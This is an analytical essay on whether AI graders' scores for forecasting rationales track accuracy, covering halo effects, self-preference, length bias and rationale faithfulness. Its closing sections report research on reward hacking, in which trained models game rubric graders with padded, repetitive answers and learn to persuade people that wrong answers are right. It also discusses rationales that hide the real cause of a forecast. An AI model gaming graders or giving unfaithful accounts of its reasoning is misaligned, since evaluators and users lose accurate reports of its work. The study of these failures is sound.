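If a grader's general impression of a rationale decides its scores on all five criteria in a rubric, those scores provide little more information than one score would. High correlations between the criteria are not enough to prove this, because a careful forecaster may really be good at both finding evidence and weighing it.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, addressed this problem in a study of 12 models that graded student essays. Sunkavalli first used a statistical model to account for each essay's overall quality, each grader's strictness and each criterion's difficulty. The correlations that remained between criteria are a better measure of halo. For the typical model, the remaining correlation was 0.19 in one set of English essays and 0.37 in another. For the trained people who had graded the same essays, it was between 0.36 and 0.59. So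 there is no good evidence that models show more halo than people do, although Sunkavalli considers the question open because an earlier comparison on different essays had suggested the opposite.

Models can still show a substantial halo effect even if they are no worse than people. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, another study from 2026, reports that when models do the grading, scores on one criterion often affect scores on others.

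Grading each criterion in a separate request helps. In Sunkavalli's test with Portuguese essays, it cut the typical remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. To see what that is worth, suppose the remaining correlation, r, comes entirely from shared errors. The average of five scores is then about as reliable as the average of

5 / (1 + 4r)

independent ones. Separate requests would raise this from 2.2 to 3.0, so five boxes would contain about three boxes' worth of information instead of two.

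The same remedy caused a problem in the EQM study, where GPT-4o gave implausible scores on one marker when it graded each marker in a separate request. Anyone who uses separate requests should therefore check the scores on rationales with obvious strengths and weaknesses.

### How far the remedies work

Hiding the author's name takes little effort, and it makes sense with human graders. Marusich and colleagues cite several studies in which people trusted a text less after learning that AI had written it. Hiding names does little with model graders, because their bias comes from the text itself. The self-preference of +1.22 places occurred with names hidden, and revealing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places.

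Rewriting every rationale in the same style would go further, since graders could no longer reward polish or recognise familiar phrasing. Chang and colleagues propose testing graders with paraphrases that preserve the facts, but have not yet done so. Rewriting has a serious drawback for forecasting, because some of what looks like style is evidence about the forecaster. "Will certainly" and "will probably" express different beliefs, and a rewrite that erased the difference would remove one of the best warnings of a bad forecast. A model might also make a muddled argument clearer while rewriting it. The finding that graders often miss changes in the strength of a claim suggests that a second model would not reliably catch these changes.

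A cap on length limits how much anyone can gain by padding, but it doesn't make length irrelevant. RewardBench, another collection of answer pairs for testing graders, was built so that the better answer was never longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues found that, as a result, a grader could get 59.7% of the pairs right by always choosing the shorter answer. Adjusting scores for length afterwards is another option, but it would have made the tournament's human ratings only slightly better at predicting accuracy.

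Using graders from several model families is the best remedy for self-preference. If one grader gives its own family's work a bonus of 0.3 points and two others give none, averaging the three reduces the bonus to 0.1. Leaving out the grader from the author's family removes it. In the trading study, Claude's explanations still ranked first without the grader from Anthropic, so self-preference could not explain their lead. The panel also prevented a false ranking of the other three systems, because each grader alone put them in a different order but their average scores across graders were almost identical.

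A panel of graders offers less protection than its size suggests. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that graders from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as graders from the same family, so a second model from the same developer adds little independent judgement. Graders also vary in strictness. The harshest of Sunkavalli's 12 graders scored 219 points lower on average than the most lenient, on a 1,000-point scale, although the scores of all 12 correlated similarly with human scores. Unless researchers put the scores on a common scale, a rationale's grade will depend on which models graded it.

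Averaging grades cannot remove a bias that every grader shares. Graders penalized short, correct trading explanations equally whether or not the panel included a grader from the writer's model family.

Another way to address the problem is to check factual claims separately and give credit only for those that are correct. In the trading study, Claude's explanations scored highest on a criterion for taking account of limits on cash and borrowing. Chang and colleagues then rewrote the criterion to require explicit arithmetic for full marks, and had GPT-5.5 regrade 120 explanations. The average score fell by 0.42 points, and Alibaba's Qwen took first place. Claude's lead had come partly from discussing the limits well rather than from calculating whether the trades respected them.

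The checker should not be the model that wrote the rationale. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs more on correctness than on most other criteria, so checking against published data or with an unrelated model would be safer. Fact-checking covers only part of a rationale. Every statement about a country's army may be true even if the forecast gives a 20% chance of a coup when the real chance is 5%.

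### Why agreement can hide a shared bias

Researchers often validate a model grader by showing that it agrees with people, but two graders' scores can be close even when they are weakly correlated. In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues found that over 94% of human ratings were within one point of the model's on a five-point scale. But if almost every rationale deserves a 3 or a 4, two graders who choose between those scores at random will always be within a point of each other. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the model grader's scores on 60 free-text answers differed from people's by only 0.75 points on average on a ten-point scale, yet the correlation between them was 0.34.

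Even a high correlation would not rule out a bias that people and models share. Imagine that both score a rationale by the same rule:

score = quality + c × length + noise

Suppose two graders each score a rationale as its quality, plus c times its length, plus noise, where quality, length and each grader's noise are independent with a variance of 1. If c is 0, the graders ignore length, and their scores have a correlation of 0.50 with each other and 0.71 with true quality. If c is 1, they give length as much weight as quality, and this shared bias raises their correlation with each other to 0.67 while lowering their correlation with quality to 0.58.

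Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two answers. These predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match about half. A model grader could agree with people fairly often by responding to the same surface features.

The regression in *Play Favorites* has the same limitation, because it treats human scores as the measure of quality. Model graders gave longer answers higher scores, but the link nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for human scores. The longer answers may have been better, or people and models may have rewarded length equally, in which case the regression would count their shared preference as quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people and models share such preferences.

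In the forecasting tournament, researchers could tell the two explanations apart because they knew the outcomes. Raters gave higher scores to longer rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. A model trained to imitate those ratings would have produced scores that closely matched the raters' and repeated their mistake.

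## Do grades of machine rationales track machine accuracy?

Models that write better-graded rationales tend to forecast better, at least on short-range questions. But that evidence mostly compares different models, and a more capable model is likely to do better at both tasks. It doesn't show that a single model's forecasts are more accurate when their rationales get better grades. Machine rationales also resemble one another, which makes them harder for a grader to tell apart, and they may not describe how the model reached its forecast.

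### Eleven models in Prophet Arena

The most direct evidence comes from Prophet Arena, where Claude Sonnet 4 graded models' reasoning about prediction-market questions. Among the five models Yang and colleagues highlight, GPT-5 had the highest average grade, 3.88 out of 5, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and, well behind, Llama 4 Scout at 2.68. GPT-5 also had the best Brier score and Llama 4 Scout the worst, but the order of the other three differed, with Gemini 2.5 Flash second on reasoning and fourth on accuracy. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.70, and with five models a random ordering would match at least that well about 12% of the time.

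An appendix gives grades for six more entries. The table lists each model's average grade, its grade for combining and weighting evidence, and its Brier score.

| Model | Average grade | Combining evidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.88 | 4.14 | 0.184 |
| o3 | 3.81 | 3.93 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.73 | 3.39 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 3.73 | 3.69 | 0.187 |
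| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.61 | 3.26 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.19 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 2.93 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.83 | 2.43 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 2.32 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 2.29 | 0.219 |

The correlation between average grade and accuracy is 0.87 across all eleven entries. It falls to 0.61 without the bottom three, which are the only entries that are not reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). With eight entries, a correlation of 0.61 could be chance (p = 0.11), and three of the eight are the same model at different effort settings.

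The grades seem reasonable. People who checked 170 of them were usually within a point, and although Claude Sonnet 4 graded its own work along with the rest, self-preference did not lift it above eighth place. The match between grades and accuracy is harder to interpret. A model with more knowledge and better general reasoning will probably write better analyses and make more accurate forecasts, even if the quality of a particular analysis has no effect on the forecast that accompanies it. A mathematics exam might therefore rank these models by accuracy about as well as the grades do.

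Suppose model A has an average grade of 4 and a Brier score of 0.18, and model B has an average grade of 3 and a Brier score of 0.22. Suppose also that within each model, grades are unrelated to accuracy. Between the two models, better grades go with better forecasts. But if someone had ten of model A's forecasts for 2050, with grades from 3 to 5, the grades wouldn't help them decide which of the ten to trust.

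To tell these situations apart, we would need to test whether a single model's better-graded forecasts are more accurate than its worse-graded ones on questions of similar difficulty. Yang and colleagues compare averages for each model and don't report a correlation across individual forecasts. The test would take little work, because every rationale they graded belongs to a market that has since resolved.

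The table also omits a grade for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the researchers ran with the same reasoning prompt as the others. Its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst of the 23 models in the benchmark, and worse than answering 50% every time. A low grade would have been good evidence for the grader, since DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length and yet forecast badly, while a high grade would have shown that the grader could fail to detect a very poor forecaster.

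The market price, which comes with no rationale, had a Brier score of 0.187. Only GPT-5 at high effort did better, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

### Good science, poor forecasts

Reasoning and accuracy at least rose together in Prophet Arena, but they diverged in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, which tested six models on a question set called CUSP. The researchers turned 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 into several kinds of questions. In one kind, the model predicts whether a result will appear by a certain date. In another, it chooses which of four technical approaches will make the advance possible. In a third, it proposes its own method, which a model grader scores from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the real solution, how specific and novel it is, and whether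 it could work.

The table shows results for advances published after each model's training data ended.

| Model | Grade for proposed method | Picked the right approach | Right about whether it would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.04 | 79% | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.18 | 59% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.02 | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS | 3.86 | 47% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 | 3.49 | 43% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 3.26 | 53% | 52% |
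| Guessing | – | 25% | 50% |

Every model was far better than chance at recognising the right approach, but none was much better than chance at predicting whether the advance would happen. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The correlation between the grades for proposed methods and accuracy on the yes-or-no questions is −0.07, so the grades don't help in choosing a forecaster.

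GPT-5.4's proposals scored far higher on average than those of the much older GPT-4o for specificity (6.2 against 2.9) and novelty (4.9 against 2.4), but only slightly higher for matching the approach that scientists really used (3.3 against 2.2). This difference is especially relevant to grading because a reader who didn't know the scientists' approach could judge only specificity and novelty.

One pair of questions concerned drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. The first asked whether a study by December 2025 would find that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", reasoning that the claim was new and narrow and that "the base rate for this exact finding" was relatively low. Scientists published the finding that December. The second question was the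 same, except that the drugs would not strengthen the pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered "yes", citing the amount of research under way and adding a caution about the details, and was wrong again. Both rationales have features that a grader would probably reward.

The study is weaker evidence against grading than these results suggest. The table compares two different tasks, because the graded texts are research proposals rather than rationales for the yes-or-no answers. The grader's scores also correlated only weakly with human scores, at 0.34, with an uncertainty range of about 0.1 to 0.55. The 60 proposals used to calculate that correlation came from only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS, which had similar average grades. This may have lowered the correlation, since graders usually agree less when the texts differ less in quality.

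Some of the yes-or-no questions may be unfair too. The researchers produced the "no" cases by altering a published claim until the paper's summary no longer supported it, but another team may still have found the altered result. Still, the questions were at least partly answerable. On 100 advances in AI, people who saw the same background evidence as GPT-4o were right 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But the researchers recruited these people after many of the results were public, and could only ask them to skip any they recognised.

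### Grading with the answers at hand

The strongest claim that reasoning grades track machine accuracy comes from forecasts of quantities over time, such as electricity use, taxi trips and share prices. Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *TFRBench*, had models explain their expectations and then forecast the next stretch of each series. They measured accuracy with a scaled error:

scaled error = average miss of the forecast / average miss from repeating the previous cycle

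The scaled error is the forecast's error divided by the average error that repeating last week's figures produced in past data. If repetition missed by 10 units on average and the forecast misses by 8, the scaled error is 0.8. A value below 1 means the forecast's error is smaller than repetition's past average.

Gemini 3 Pro graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on its relevance to the domain, the correctness of its forecasting, its use of events, and whether its numbers followed from its logic. Ahamed and colleagues report that models with higher grades consistently had lower errors. They compared models with one another, as in Prophet Arena, and acknowledge that general capability improves both grades and accuracy.

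Their results also allow some comparisons of the same model across settings. In one setting, the model reasoned from past data alone. In another, it also looked up past events and predicted future ones. The table shows how the error and the average of the four grades changed when the researchers added events.

| Model and data | Scaled error | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, electricity | 2.85 → 1.33 | 2.85 → 3.60 |
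| Gemma 3 27B, car parts | 13.0 → 0.57 | 1.93 → 2.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B, solar power | 6.24 → 1.42 | 1.65 → 1.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, cloud storage | 1.12 → 5.46 | 3.36 → 2.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, road traffic | 1.43 → 1.29 | 3.16 → 2.79 |

In four of the five cases, the grade moved in the same direction as accuracy, including one where the extra material made the forecasts much worse. These are only a few cases from a larger set, so the count is weak evidence, but they are closer to the right kind of test than a ranking of models is.

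The grader compared each explanation with a reference explanation, which a team of AI agents had written with access to events from the period being forecast. The system checked the forecast from each draft reference against the real outcome and had the agents try again if it did no better than repetition. It discarded 84% of the 103,660 drafts. An explanation that resembles one of the remaining drafts is therefore likely to match what really happened. This means the grades depended partly on knowledge of the outcome, which no one can have yet for a forecast for 2050.

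A second check in the study has a similar flaw. The agent that scored the drafts was given their errors and instructed to reserve the top score for forecasts with an excellent error, such as one below 0.5. Ahamed and colleagues take the fact that it gave higher scores to drafts with lower errors as evidence that its scores are reliable.

The researchers also had three experts judge 20 drafts without seeing the errors or the agent's scores. The experts rated the drafts that had passed the filter higher, by 1.16 points for forecasting and 0.29 for logic. This is encouraging, but the sample was very small and the successful drafts had been written with knowledge of later events. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated 50 successful summaries from 50 failed ones much more sharply, with average scores of 4.36 and 1.62. That gap would be remarkable if Claude had judged the text alone, but unsurprising if it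 had been given the same instructions as the original agent, including the error.

Forecasts were sometimes most accurate when the model gave no reasoning to grade. When Gemma 3 27B forecast car-part sales directly, its scaled error was 0.44, lower than in either setting that included an explanation. On Amazon's share price, asking for reasoning raised the error from 0.715 to 1.114. Ahamed and colleagues attribute such failures to "narrative bias", in which a model generates a causal story for movements that are mostly noise and then adjusts its forecast to fit.

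### When every rationale has the same virtues

Grades can identify better forecasters only if forecasters receive different grades. Machine rationales may vary much less than the human rationales on which researchers developed the grades, because a model can cite a base rate and a counterargument every time. This reduced variation, which statisticians call range restriction, would weaken the correlation between grades and accuracy.

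The EQM composite shows how large the loss could be. When Karvetski and colleagues applied it to people's forecasts from 2025, its correlation with forecasters' accuracy was 0.46, so differences in grades accounted for 21% of the variation in accuracy (0.46² = 0.21). If a group of machine forecasters had only 30% of that spread in grades, and a one-point difference in grade still corresponded to the same difference in accuracy, the correlation would be much lower. Variation is proportional to the square of the spread, so the part that grades account for would shrink to 0.3² × 0.21 = 0.019, while the other 0.79 would stay the same. Grades would then account for 0.019 of a total of 0.81, or 2.4%, which is a correlation of about 0.15.

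The general formula is

new r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

where u is the new spread of grades divided by the old one. With r = 0.46 and u = 0.3, it gives 0.138/0.899 = 0.15. The chance that the better-graded of two forecasters is the more accurate one falls from 65% to 55%. For single forecasts, where the correlation was 0.16 to begin with, it falls from 55% to less than 52%.

The 30% is an assumption, but the Prophet Arena figures show the same effect. Removing the three models that do not reason at length cuts the spread of average grades to 37% of its original size. The formula predicts that the correlation will fall from 0.87 to 0.55, and it actually falls to 0.61.

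The formula assumes that accuracy changes linearly with grades and that the other causes of accuracy vary as much as before. Either assumption could be wrong for machines. If the other causes also varied less, the correlation would fall less, and if their spread shrank to 30% of what it was, the correlation would stay at 0.46. But human forecasters' accuracy improved with their grades mainly at the bottom of the scale. Machine rationales will probably cluster near the top, where even a full point made little difference to human accuracy, so the correlation could fall further than the formula predicts.

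Some criteria no longer distinguish well between models. In *TFRBench*, three models that forecast Apple's share price using events all scored between 4.98 and 5.00 for domain relevance, but their scores for forecasting correctness ranged from 2.5 to 3.3. The eight reasoning models in Prophet Arena also received similar grades for handling uncertainty (3.66 to 3.95) and use of sources (3.40 to 3.71).

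The eight entries differed much more on how well they combined evidence, with grades from 2.93 to 4.14. Grades on this criterion had a correlation of 0.78 with accuracy, compared with 0.22 to 0.49 for the other four criteria. Yang and colleagues conclude that once models can find and extract evidence, further gains depend on higher-order reasoning. Range restriction may explain part of the pattern, since a criterion whose grades vary more has a better chance of correlating with accuracy. The 0.78 may also be partly luck, because it is the highest of five correlations computed on eight related entries.

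Another problem with applying the EQM weights to machine text is that the researchers fitted them to notes by people, with a median length of 35 words. Only 19% of those notes showed any statistical reasoning, a marker scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. If 98% of machine rationales showed it, the marker's standard deviation would fall from 0.39 among human notes to 0.14 among machine rationales. Nearly every machine rationale would score about two human standard deviations above the human average on that marker, however good or bad the forecast. The composite might then rank most machines above most people because models write full paragraphs and volunteers write two sentences.

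Refitting the weights to machine rationales with known outcomes would correct the scale, but it could not restore lost variation. Researchers would have to look for features on which machine rationales still differ, such as whether the base rate comes from a suitable set of past cases. GPT-5.4's mistaken answer about the painkillers cited a base rate, so a marker that only checks for one would have given it full credit.

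### Whether the reasons produced the number

Even a well-reasoned rationale may not describe how the model produced its forecast. Researchers call a rationale faithful to the degree that it does. For example, a model might take its number mainly from a market price but write two paragraphs about polling. The rationale would be unfaithful even if every statement about the polls were true and relevant.

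The answers to CUSP's yes-or-no questions give good reason to doubt that grades of machine rationales track accuracy. Llama 3.3 answered "yes" to 93% of the claims that came true and to 91% of the altered claims that, according to the researchers, did not. GPT-OSS answered "yes" to only 18% of the true claims and 22% of the altered ones. Each model's general tendency towards one answer explains these results far better than the scientific details do. But a rationale for any one answer would naturally discuss the science, and a grader reading it alone could not see the tendency.

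Similarly, models' predictions in the CUSP study clustered on a few dates, whichever advance they were forecasting. A model might explain that a discovery needs several more years of animal trials, even though it gives the same date for many unrelated discoveries.

The evidence from Prophet Arena is more ambiguous. Yang and colleagues compared 12 models' forecasts under a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning with their forecasts under the ordinary prompt. Brier scores went up for six models and down for six, with an average change of less than 0.001. The researchers infer that the reasoning prompt mainly produced a structured summary and did not improve the prediction.

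If that is right, the grader was assessing a write-up, and the model would have given much the same forecast without it. The write-up could still be accurate, because a reasoning model may go through the same steps under either prompt and report them more fully when asked. The average could also have stayed the same while individual forecasts moved in both directions.

Market prices probably influence models' forecasts more than their rationales reveal. Prophet Arena gives models the current price, and their forecasts generally stayed close to it. Yet the grading instructions rank prices below official data and news, so a model that honestly explained its forecast as "mostly the market price" would lose marks. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same news twice, once with a price of 70% and once with a false price of 40%. If the forecast drops from 68% to 45% and the rationale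 discusses only the news both times, it has left out the main cause.

### Forecasts with no single line of reasoning

Faithfulness is harder to define when a system combines many forecasts. Suppose five runs of a model give 10%, 12%, 15%, 30% and 33%, and the system reports their average, 20%. None of the five rationales supports 20%. The first three might describe a stable government and the last two a looming crisis. A faithful explanation of the 20% would be that it is the average of five runs that disagreed, but that explanation would score badly on most rubrics.

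Yang and colleagues tried several ways of combining answers, including averaging the probabilities from four differently worded prompts. They also asked each model ten times for a plain "yes" or "no" and used the share of "yes" answers as the forecast. Seven "yes" answers out of ten would become 70%, although the model was never asked whether 70% was right. This method produced much worse forecasts than asking for a probability directly. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.239 with the "yes" or "no" method and 0.165 with the direct one.

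In Cassi AI's ForecastBench system, one model picks the final number using other models' forecasts. It could write a faithful rationale for its own choice, but it can only describe second-hand how the other models reached their forecasts. Human crowds have the same problem when their forecasts are combined into a median, because nobody writes a rationale for the median.

One way around this problem is to grade each rationale separately and average the grades. The average would measure the quality of the inputs but not the final step of combining them. That step may account for much of the system's accuracy, because a good way of combining forecasts can produce a good forecast from mediocre ones.

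### Changing the reasons to see whether the forecast moves

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change a stated reason and ask for the forecast again. For example, a rationale might give a 20% chance of a coup because soldiers have gone unpaid. An experimenter could edit it to say that the soldiers were paid last week, leave the rest unchanged, and have the model make a forecast from the new text. If the forecast is still 20%, the unpaid wages probably did not matter, but if it falls to 8%, they can affect the forecast.

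This test shows only that an argument in the rationale can affect the forecast. A model may respond to an argument about wages when it reads one, even if it originally reached 20% some other way and added the wages afterwards. The evidence would be stronger if the test were combined with a change to the model's inputs, such as removing the news story about wages before the model starts. If wages drove the original forecast, the forecast should then move by a similar amount, and the rationale should stop mentioning wages.

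Another approach is to build a system that must write its reasoning before it forecasts. In *TFRBench*, one agent writes the reasoning, and a separate agent uses it and the past data to produce a numerical forecast. The system then summarizes the reasoning, makes a new forecast from the summary, and keeps the summary only if that forecast is still accurate. This tests whether the written reasons are enough to produce a good forecast. The second agent could still ignore part of the text and extend the past pattern, so the design makes faithfulness more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

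Ahamed and colleagues found that giving a model the selected reasoning raised the share of forecasts that beat simple repetition from 40.2% to 56.6%, and from 30.7% to 70.4% for solar power. They describe the reasoning as "causally effective", but much of the gain may come from selection. The system made about ten drafts for each solar series, and 13% of all drafts passed its filter. If the drafts were independent, at least one of the ten would pass about 76% of the time, even if the agents learned nothing from feedback.

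The researchers also altered 50 reference explanations, for instance by adding made-up events. The scoring agent's average mark fell from 4.22 to 1.34, and it rejected 94% of the altered explanations. The scoring agent could therefore detect crude tampering, but the test doesn't show whether the original reasons had determined the forecasts, which would require measuring how far the forecasts moved.

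Another experiment in the same study suggests that events may matter less than explanations imply. When the researchers told ordinary models which events would really happen, the average scaled error across 100 cases fell only from 1.78 to 1.76. A model may mention a heatwave prominently in its rationale but make little good use of it in its forecast.

### Why an unfaithful rationale could still be useful

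Someone who only wants to pick accurate forecasters can reply that rationales don't need to be faithful, as long as their grades correlate with accuracy. They can correlate even if the forecaster made up the rationale afterwards. A model that understands a country's politics well may reach a sound forecast by an opaque route, then use the same understanding to write a sound explanation, while a model with a poor understanding may do both badly. The better explanation would then come from the better forecaster, even though neither explanation described how the model reached its forecast.

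Evidence from human rationales supports this reply. People also settle on a number by instinct and justify it later, but Karvetski and colleagues still found a useful correlation between grades and accuracy. Their grader could not tell which rationales described the reasoning that had led to the forecast.

If the rationale and the forecast share only a common cause, however, either can change without the other. A new model might write much better explanations without forecasting any better, as the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 suggests can happen, and training a model to please a grader could widen the gap between explanation quality and accuracy. Researchers would therefore have to recheck the correlation between grades and accuracy for every new model, on resolved questions. If the rationale were faithful, they would at least have a reason to expect the correlation to last, because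 mistakes in the text would be mistakes in the process that produced the forecast.

Unfaithfulness also matters to anyone who wants to act on the reasons. Suppose the minister with the 35% forecast for 2050 learns that the forecast's stated assumption about migration is wrong. If the model relied heavily on that assumption to reach 35%, the minister knows the forecast needs to change and can ask the model to redo it. But if the model reached 35% some other way, the minister can't tell from the correction whether the forecast was too high or too low, or whether it was about right.

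## What happens when forecasters write for the grader?

GPT-4o did not exist when forecasters wrote the 55,463 rationales that Karvetski and colleagues used it to grade, so the forecasters could not have tailored their writing to it. Forecasters will start writing for the grader if governments use grades to choose whom to consult, or companies use them to choose which AI system to buy. A high grade could then mean that a forecaster reasons well, or only that the forecaster has learned what earns high grades. In a large experiment on people, rewarding good reasoning led to somewhat less accurate forecasts than rewarding accuracy did. Language models can tailor their answers to a grader much more than people can, because training can keep raising their grades long after the quality of the answers has started to fall. Even so, training on a rubric has improved at least one AI forecaster.

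### People who answered for their reasoning

In the last season of the 2011–2015 tournament, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues tested what happens when forecasters are held accountable for their reasoning (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017). They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to three groups. Everyone took the same 90-minute course in the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines and could answer up to 137 questions over ten months. The researchers told the outcome group that only accuracy counted, the process group that only the quality of their reasoning counted, and the hybrid group that both counted equally.

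The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half came from usefulness ratings by forecasters on the parallel platform. The other half came from four habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier seasons: updating often, citing links, clicking on news stories and writing comments worth flagging. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted. The reward for the top scorers was the status of "Super Process Analyst".

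| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Views of a comment that led the reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so the process group's deficit of 0.053 equals about 0.027 on the 0-to-1 scale usually used for yes-or-no questions. Individual members differed less than the group averages did. On the 0-to-2 scale, people in the process group scored 0.018 worse than people in the outcome group, a barely significant difference. Hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as those in the outcome group. The outcome group's lead over the process group was larger on questions from later in the season.

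The growing gap suggests that the outcome group was learning something the process group was not. But members of the outcome group also received an accuracy score whenever a question resolved, while the process group learned the outcomes but got no Brier scores until the season ended. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of writing for a grade from the effect of getting less feedback.

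Readers benefited from the process group's efforts. Across all groups, 85% of readers' updates made their forecasts more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the comment. At that rate, 1,000 views of process-group comments would lead to about 90 better forecasts and 16 worse ones, compared with 70 and 12 for the outcome group. Rewarding explanations made them more persuasive, which helped readers, but the people who wrote them made slightly worse forecasts themselves.

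The study's *Appendix* reports that the process group's comments scored 0.17 points higher than the outcome group's on the five-point scale. The difference shrank to 0.01 after the researchers accounted for the length of the comments and the number of guidelines that writers reported using. Within each group, people who reported using more guidelines were more accurate. This link was about equally strong in all three groups, so the incentive did not break it. But anyone who used the ratings to choose between the process and outcome groups would have picked the less accurate one.

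Nobody can reward accuracy on a question about 2050 for decades, so the realistic alternative to rewarding good reasoning may be to reward nothing. A separate group of forecasters who were accountable to no one scored 0.411, far worse than the process group. That comparison is weak, because the researchers recruited these forecasters differently and gave them neither training nor feedback. But Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that accountability sometimes leads people to conform to their audience's views. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve judgment on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

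### Picking the best of a hundred drafts

The process group had ten months and wrote its own comments. A forecaster with a language model can produce a hundred rationales in an afternoon and submit the one that a grader likes best. Suppose the grader scores each draft by the rule

grade = quality + style

where quality is whatever in the text goes with accurate forecasting, and style is everything else the grader likes, such as length or polish. Suppose also that the two are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations of σq and σs. The best of 100 drafts will typically have a grade about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so

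gain in grade = 2.5 × √(σq² + σs²)

gain in quality = gain in grade × σq² / (σq² + σs²)

The fraction in the second formula is quality's share of the variation in grades. The more the drafts differ in style, the smaller this share is and the more the forecaster's choice between drafts depends on style. If quality and style both have a standard deviation of 1, the grade rises by 3.5 and quality by 1.8. If the standard deviation of style is 3 and that of quality is still 1, the grade rises by 7.9 and quality by 0.8.

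Choosing among drafts distorts comparisons between forecasters, even though it doesn't lower quality in this example. Suppose Anna's rationales average 2 points higher in quality than Ben's. Anna submits the only draft she writes, while Ben submits the highest-graded of 100. Measured from Ben's average, Anna's expected grade and quality are both 2.0. With equal spreads in quality and style, Ben's expected grade is 3.5 and his expected quality is 1.8, so he gets the better grade for slightly worse reasoning. With the wider spread in style, his expected grade is 7.9 and his expected quality is 0.8.

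Even if Ben's rationale improves, his forecast may not. If he analyses the question afresh for each draft and gives each draft its own probability, choosing the best reasoning may also lead him to a better probability. But if he settles on 20% and then asks a model for 100 justifications, his forecast and its Brier score will be the same whichever one he submits.

Ben can also skip the selection and change the style directly. If he discovers that the grader gives higher grades to numbered lists, he can tell his model to use them. The grade may then rise by 3.5 while quality stays the same, or falls if the lists crowd out the argument. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly splits a model grader's score into true quality, bias and random noise. Training goes wrong when the gains in score accumulate in the bias.

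### Training against a grader

Reinforcement learning both selects answers and directly changes the model's style. A model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model then writes its next batch in a style closer to what the grader scores highly, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times.

Researchers first measured this danger with reward models, which learn to predict the answers people prefer. As *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts, Gao and colleagues showed that training a model against a reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score its answers get from a better reward model not used in training. This is called over-optimization, and it means that a proxy keeps improving after it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval could make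 a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

Developers have since turned to rubrics, hoping that narrow, explicit criteria would be harder to exploit than a general impression, but experiments from 2026 show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 training steps, they tested each model on a different set of questions, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers.

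On the medical questions, both graders' scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The decline was steeper in science, where Claude's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. Consistently generous grading could not explain why Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

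A better grader helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models check the criteria that a model had newly met according to its training grader. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical grading mistakes were crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that touched on the right topic without making the required point.

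But a grader can apply a rubric correctly and still favour worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the answers a model gave before and after it was trained with the stronger grader. They preferred the trained model on 86% of the medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

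The rubrics put 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 9% on things it should get right or avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Forecasting rubrics can have the same imbalance. Prophet Arena's rubric mostly gives credit for visible features, such as reliable sources and explicit weights, which a model can learn to supply whatever probability it gives.

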